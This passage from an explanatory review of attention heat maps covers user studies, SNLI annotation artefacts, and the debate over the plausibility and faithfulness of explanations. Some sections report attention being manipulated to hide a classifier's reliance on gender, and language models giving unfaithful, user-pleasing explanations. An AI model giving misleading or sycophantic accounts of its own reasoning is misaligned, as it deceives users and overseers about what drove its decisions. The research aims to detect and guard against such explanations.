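| Attention shown to readers | Predictions that seemed influenced by gender | Rating of the highlights |
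|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Trained to differ from ordinary attention | 0% | 1.00 |

All three classifiers were about equally accurate and relied on gender. The students still thought the classifier whose highlights hid the gender words never used gender, and they trusted its highlights almost as much as the ordinary ones. Its attention had moved to words like "medicine", which are a believable reason to predict that someone is a physician.

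The classifier in the last row used the method from Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 test. It usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students rightly concluded that this word did not explain the predictions. But even with this classifier, none of them suspected gender. They seem to have concluded from the lack of colour on "Ms." that the model had not used it, although they did not believe the rest of the map. Uncoloured words may therefore mislead people even when they distrust the highlighted ones.

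The experiment had only three readers, so it shows that such deception is possible but does not establish how common it would be. It also included no biographies without highlights, so it is unclear how often the students would have suspected gender from the text and the prediction alone.

Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated BERT's averaged attention, cutting the mean share that its heads gave to gender words from 13.9% to 0.01% with no loss of accuracy. However, the students saw only maps from recurrent networks, and the attention in those maps had changed through training rather than editing.

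A more direct test for aggregated maps would use a transformer with a known fault. Researchers would show lay readers its averaged attention before and after a developer filtered out the evidence of that fault, and ask the readers what they thought the model had relied on. Pruthi and colleagues' experiment is probably the closest to this, but it falls far short of establishing how ordinary readers would respond.

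Readers can also invent reasons for the words a map highlights. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) interviewed people who saw the words that a classifier used to detect fake reviews. When participants could not make sense of a highlighted word, they either ignored it or made up an explanation with no basis in the model's behaviour. Also seeing a description of the wider pattern behind the words, such as a tendency to use extreme superlatives, helped them compare the model's approach with their own, and they accepted some patterns and rejected others.

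A reader's trust is not a reliable sign that an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier research on written explanations from language models, including an experiment in which people saw explanations one at a time. They trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. The same probably applies to heat maps, because a reader who sees only one map has nothing to compare it with.

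### Do highlights help people catch errors?

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, reported one of the more positive results on whether highlights help users make better decisions. They asked crowdworkers to identify fake hotel reviews, with or without help from a simple classifier that was 87% accurate. Their heat map coloured the ten words with the largest classifier weights, which, unlike attention weights, directly determine the classifier's output. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each.

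| Help from the classifier | Accuracy of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Its label | 61.9% |
| Its label and a heat map | 72.5% |
| Its label and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heat map raised people's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points compared with the label alone. But people did so poorly at this task that their best strategy would have been to always accept the label, which would have made them 87% accurate. Anything that made them follow the classifier more often would therefore improve their accuracy. The heat map had nearly the same effect as telling people that the classifier was very accurate, so it may have worked mainly as a recommendation to accept the label.

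Lai and Tan also tested a heat map that coloured random words. Participants followed the classifier in 73.4% of cases with random colours and in 78.7% with real ones, both significantly more often than with the label alone. The difference suggests that people got something useful from the real map, but the result for random colours suggests that highlights can increase trust even if they contain no information about the model.

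The more important test is whether people follow the classifier less when it is wrong. Lai and Tan's figures imply that participants with the real heat map accepted about 79% of the correct labels and about 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who saw a heat map without a label did slightly better than chance, but this may have been due to the training examples. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake training review and looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

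In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment in which accepting every label would not be the best strategy. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with help from a classifier that was about as accurate as they were. The classifier got 42 of the 50 reviews in each set right, and participants earned a bonus only if they did better than that. About 100 people took part in each version. LIME produced the highlights, and everyone who got help also saw the classifier's confidence.

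On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the classifier was 84% accurate. People who saw the classifier's label and confidence were 89% accurate. Those who also saw highlights for the predicted label were 88% accurate, which was not a significant difference. Highlights also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on book reviews.

These averages conceal opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting only the words that support a label can hide the evidence against it. For example, a reader may stop at a highlighted positive opening and overlook the negative ending.

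When the classifier mislabeled a book review, people who saw highlights were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the classifier's confidence. Bansal and colleagues think this happened because most of the classifier's mistakes on books were obvious to people. Participants received feedback after every review and may have learned to trust the classifier less. Highlights can therefore help people reject a wrong label, at least when they could probably have spotted the mistake themselves.

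Bansal and colleagues tried to make readers more critical by also colouring words that supported the opposite label. They did this for all reviews in one version and only for low-confidence predictions in another. The second version made people less likely to agree with the classifier when its confidence was low, but neither version significantly improved overall accuracy. Low confidence was already a good warning of mistakes, because seven of the eight mistakes in each set had a confidence below the median of about 89%.

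In one version of the experiment, a researcher picked a short, convincing phrase for each label instead of using LIME, and the display presented these phrases as the classifier's explanation. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these phrases found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the label and confidence. Yet the phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions than LIME highlights did, so people's opinions of a map are a poor guide to whether it helps them.

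*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), a study of toxic social media posts, found that explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with the model. The explanations made the task less demanding and somewhat changed the kinds of mistakes people made. Less effort may benefit someone who moderates posts all day, even if the decisions are no better. The result also shows that highlights do not always make people more likely to accept a model's judgement.

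More recent experiments have mostly tested language models that write out their reasoning. In *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", a language model marks the facts from the question that its answer uses. The model writes these highlights itself, so they are not attribution scores. People took about 47 seconds to judge whether an answer was correct with the highlights and 62 seconds without. The highlights helped them recognise correct answers, but also made them more inclined to believe answers in general. *HoT* estimates that the highlights would still improve accuracy on typical datasets, because the model is right more often than wrong. This is the same kind of benefit as in Lai and Tan's experiment, and it shrinks or reverses when a model makes many mistakes.

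*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and asked people how much they trusted it. Trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Participants noticed contradictions and invented facts much more often than missing steps. If heat maps work similarly, the hardest fault to notice will be an influential word that has no colour. The students who saw no colour on "Ms." missed this kind of fault.

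### What a display can tell its reader

Lay readers cannot tell from the colours how a developer made a map, but the developer could explain this in a short label. The table shows possible labels for the invented "sequel" map after the developer removes stop words and punctuation.

| Information | Possible label | Mistake it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer combined the weights | "Colours show attention averaged over the model's heads. They do not measure each word's effect." | Treating the colours as shares of the decision |
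| What the developer filtered out | "This map hides common words and punctuation, which received half of the attention." | Assuming that the model ignored every blank word |
| How the colours relate to the scores | "Attention was 26% for 'sequel' and 24% for 'slow'." | Seeing a large difference between almost equal scores |
| What an ablation test found | "Without 'sequel', the model's confidence in 'negative' falls from 90% to 55%." | Trusting a map that does not match the model's behaviour |

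The ablation result is the most useful of these because it gives information about the model that the map alone cannot. If the developer had also doubled the scores of adjectives, making "slow" the top word, they would have to state on the label that removing "slow" barely changes the confidence, which would warn readers not to rely on the highlighting. Testing the top word takes only one more run of the model per text, though the test still has the usual weaknesses of ablation.

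A developer who cannot test every map could report how well the method did on similar texts, but the wording would matter. Lai and Tan found that people trusted their classifier more when the display included any accuracy figure, even a false one of 50%, than when it included none. Adding that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed this effect. A label such as "in 4 out of 10 reviews, removing the top word did not lower the model's confidence" may therefore be easier to understand than a percentage or a comprehensiveness score.

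*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) showed 83 people a biased model with different amounts of explanation. The additional information was correct but did not help anyone judge whether the model was accurate or fair, and it led to unjustified support for the model. A long technical description of layers and heads could have the same effect on lay readers, who may take the detail as a sign of quality. It seems better to show the ablation result beside the map and put the technical description behind a link.

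Some displays let readers test for themselves whether a highlighted word matters. *RECAST* (2021) presents a tool for people whose comments a toxicity classifier has flagged. The tool underlines words according to the classifier's attention, and users can replace a word and immediately see how the toxicity score changes. Most people would probably try replacing only the words they already suspect, so a tool like this might not reveal an influence as unexpected as "via mobile" unless it also suggested words to change.

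The display should show the model's confidence whether or not it includes a map. The medical experts found confidence much more helpful than highlighted words, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment it improved accuracy as much alone as with highlights. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which confidence scores gave people a more realistic level of trust without improving their decisions, because people could not tell right from wrong answers that had similar scores.

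None of these experiments tested whether labels like those in the table change how people read an attention map. Until someone tests this, a developer whose maps fail an ablation test has little reason to expect a warning to correct the impression the colours give. Showing lay readers the prediction and its confidence without a map would be safer.

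## When a faithful explanation should look wrong

If a classifier has learned to use the wrong words, a faithful map of its decisions should look wrong to a person. The "via mobile" review was invented, but researchers have documented a real case in SNLI, the natural language inference dataset to which e-SNLI later added human highlights.

### Telltale words in SNLI

To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one definitely true given the first (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). A model should have to compare each new sentence with the original to find its label. However, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the new sentences, and it got 67.0% of the labels right. Always choosing the most common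 label would have got 34.3% right.

The second sentences contained clues, known as annotation artefacts, which probably came from crowd workers' shortcuts for writing quickly.

| Label | Words that suggest it | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" | Replacing a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "because" | Adding a detail or a reason |
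| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "never", "sleeping" | Negating the first sentence or describing an incompatible activity |

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example of an entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues then trained three of the best inference models of the time on the full pairs. The most accurate one correctly labeled 93.4% of the pairs that the simple classifier had got right, but only 72.7% of those it had got wrong. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because pairs without clues may also be harder for other reasons.

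*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in newer data too, in sentence pairs written by language models. But they may be avoidable, since two large models scored below chance on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, when they saw only the second sentence.

### What a filter does to the warning

Suppose a model is given "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The dogs are not sleeping". The second sentence follows from the first, but the model predicts "contradiction" because "not" and "sleeping" usually appeared in contradictions during training. A faithful map would colour these two words and leave the first sentence blank. That would look odd for a task about comparing sentences, but it would reveal that the model isn't comparing them.

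A filter that keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives would remove the colour from "not", leaving the strongest colour on "sleeping", which seems to conflict with "running". A developer would probably conclude that the model had compared the verbs and overlooked the negation. They might then try to make the model give "not" more weight, which could worsen the fault.

The filter that Nguyen and colleagues applied to e-SNLI would have removed "no", "not" and "never" from every map. If their network relied on these words, the filter hid part of the fault while improving the plausibility score.

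Some artefacts look reasonable even without a filter. The SNLI instructions gave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral sentence for the same pair of dogs. An added purpose like "to catch a stick" is a clue that a sentence is neutral, but a person would also highlight the phrase, because the first sentence does not mention a stick. A plausible map therefore does not rule out a model that relies on such clues. A better check is to run the model without the first sentence. If its label and confidence barely change across many pairs, it is probably not comparing the sentences.

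### The case against pursuing plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness applies to human rationales as well as to ratings. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* points out that an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, whereas human rationales reflect what a model should do. In the dog example, annotators would mark the words that make the second sentence true. They could not mark a good reason for "contradiction", because there isn't one. A map that accurately shows the model's mistake would therefore lose points for its accuracy. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes plausibility scores in general on the same grounds, because they penalize accurate explanations of models that make decisions differently from people.

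In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020; journal version 2021), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that even technically faithful highlights can mislead people. They examined systems in which one component selects some words and another predicts the label from those words alone. Many researchers considered these highlights faithful because the second component receives no other input. But readers also attribute intentions to the system. They may assume, for example, that it summarized the important evidence before making a decision.

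Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the problem with an invented review whose writer is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. In this example, "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews, and changing it to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The model's first component has learned to imitate human highlights, so it uses "Iran" to choose a negative label but passes only "disappointed" to the second component, which predicts "negative" from that word. The highlight is plausible, and the second component did use it, but the reader learns nothing about the influence of "Iran".

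Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the pattern of highlighting could reveal the label without the words. For one system, a separate classifier that saw only which positions were highlighted predicted the system's decision for 69% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the system used the pattern. Attention maps differ in that words with little attention can still affect the output, but readers may misinterpret these maps in the same way.

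Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection is that a person who asks for an explanation usually wants to understand the decision, whereas a system designed for plausibility serves to persuade them that the decision is right. For wrong decisions, they compare this difference to the one between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. A developer who filters a map to make it easier to read may not intend to persuade anyone, but the reader can still end up with a convincing justification for a mistake.

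As a remedy, they proposed making the prediction from the full text first, then selecting words that produce the same prediction on their own. The highlighting can then be read as meaning only that these words support the prediction. This method might not reveal the influence of "Iran", because "disappointed" might also be enough for a negative label.

### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

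Plausibility is a popular criterion despite these objections. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

Jin and colleagues object to plausibility as a criterion even when explanations are reasonably faithful. Their main concern is plausible explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading explanations. If a developer makes maps more plausible without changing the model, the maps for wrong predictions become more convincing too. A part-of-speech filter, for instance, has this effect because it treats right and wrong predictions alike.

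They also prove that such explanations cannot help a person and a model do better together than the more accurate of the two does alone. A simplified version of the argument uses m for the model's accuracy, h for the person's accuracy and a for the chance that the person accepts the model's label. If a is the same for right and wrong labels, and people who reject a label fall back on their usual accuracy, then

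team accuracy = a × m + (1 − a) × h

This is a weighted average, so it cannot be higher than both m and h. With a model accuracy of 0.80, a human accuracy of 0.70 and an acceptance rate of 0.90, the team's accuracy is 0.79. If the person instead accepts 95% of the model's correct labels but only 50% of its wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to about 0.86. To be useful in this way, an explanation has to be less convincing when the model is wrong.

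The proof assumes that only the explanation's plausibility affects whether people accept a label, but people also read the text. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people and the classifier did better together on beer reviews than either did alone, even without highlights. The proof shows that plausibility contributes nothing to teamwork if it is unrelated to whether the model is right, but it does not rule out good teamwork with plausible maps.

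The evidence on that relationship comes mainly from medical images. In an earlier study of two tasks, the same research group found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. Another of their studies, on grading brain tumours, found low to moderate correlations, around 0.3 to 0.4, between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. Jin and colleagues recommend measuring this relationship instead of plausibility alone, so that a method scores well if its maps look worse when the model makes mistakes. They compare explanations to statistical tests, which should not favour the hypothesis someone hopes to confirm.

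### The case for plausibility

Defenders of plausibility can fairly reply that an explanation is useless if nobody can read it. BERT's full set of attention tables records its attention exactly, but no reader could use it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) therefore treats both plausibility and faithfulness as desirable.

However, people can understand an explanation without finding it a good reason. Jin and colleagues describe a model that recognizes a bee from the flower next to it. A heat map on the flower is hard to interpret until a caption describes the highlighted features, and even then a flower is a bad reason to identify a bee. A developer could similarly explain a highlight on "via mobile" by adding that most reviews posted from phones in the training data were negative. Readers would then understand the strange highlight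 without the developer having to remove it.

People outside the field need clear explanations most, since they cannot be expected to interpret layers and heads. In interviews for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), experts discussed explanations that put users' understanding ahead of an exact match with the model. The resulting framework treats plausibility as one of several criteria, because people are unlikely to use an explanation that makes no sense to them. One expert warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in medicine.

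Lay readers need whole words, a simple colour scale and a plain description of what the colours mean, but the map does not have to match their expectations. A match may even discourage them from looking further. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on research into how people make sense of events, which suggests that they tend to settle for a plausible account instead of searching for an accurate one. In one of its examples, a radiologist who finds a heat map plausible might not notice that the model relies on a spurious correlation. Lay readers are in a worse position because they usually lack the knowledge to spot the problem and the access to the model to test for it.

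In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) answer the ethical objection. They agree that nobody should adjust an explanation method to persuade users, but see no such problem with changing the model so that it bases its decisions on more human-like reasons. They trained classifiers to respond more strongly to human-marked words than to random words from the same text, and left the explanation method, LIME, unchanged.

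Plausibility improved in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on hate speech, plausibility, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, rose by 1.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 0.8. A simpler classifier gained 7.0 points in plausibility on the same data but lost 9.4 in accuracy. Faithfulness results were mixed, with sufficiency usually improving and comprehensiveness usually falling slightly. Sufficiency may have improved partly because the classifiers' training included human-marked words without the rest of the text, much as the sufficiency test does.

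This defends training on human rationales better than it defends editing finished maps, because training can change what the model relies on. But the defence works only if the explanation method can detect that change. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a perfectly faithful method, which they do not have, although they consider LIME and SHAP good enough in their experiments.

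They also endorse a more modest position from Zhou and colleagues (2022), who prefer the one that agrees better with people when two explanations are equally correct. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but two maps with equal faithfulness scores may not be equally correct, and one may show a fault that the other doesn't.

The most persuasive argument for plausibility is that agreement with human reasons can show that a model has learned the intended task. If one inference model relies on "dogs" and "animals" while another relies on "not" and "sleeping", the first is more likely to work on new sentences, so a developer has good reason to prefer it even if both are equally accurate on SNLI.

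But this holds only if the developer already knows that the maps are faithful. Suppose half of the available models have learned the task and half rely on artefacts. With a fairly faithful method, 90% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones might produce a plausible map. A model with a plausible map then has an 82% chance of being sound. If a filter makes the maps look better on average and raises these rates to 95% and 90%, the chance falls to 51%, so a plausible map is almost no evidence that the model is sound.

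### The same dispute over written explanations

Language models can now explain their answers in fluent sentences, so the dispute extends beyond heat maps. In a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues call these explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", partly because models tend to agree with their users and have no access to the process that produced their answers. They also doubt that removing words is a fair test, since a language model may still answer from memory when the relevant words are missing. They want researchers to measure whether explanations help people make decisions and act on them, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They suggest using language models to translate the results of more faithful methods into plain language, with a check for invented claims. They also suggest treating written explanations as arguments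 for people to evaluate. This seems to make faithfulness less important, because a doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's records whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. A heat map offers much less to check, because its only claim is that certain words mattered to the model.
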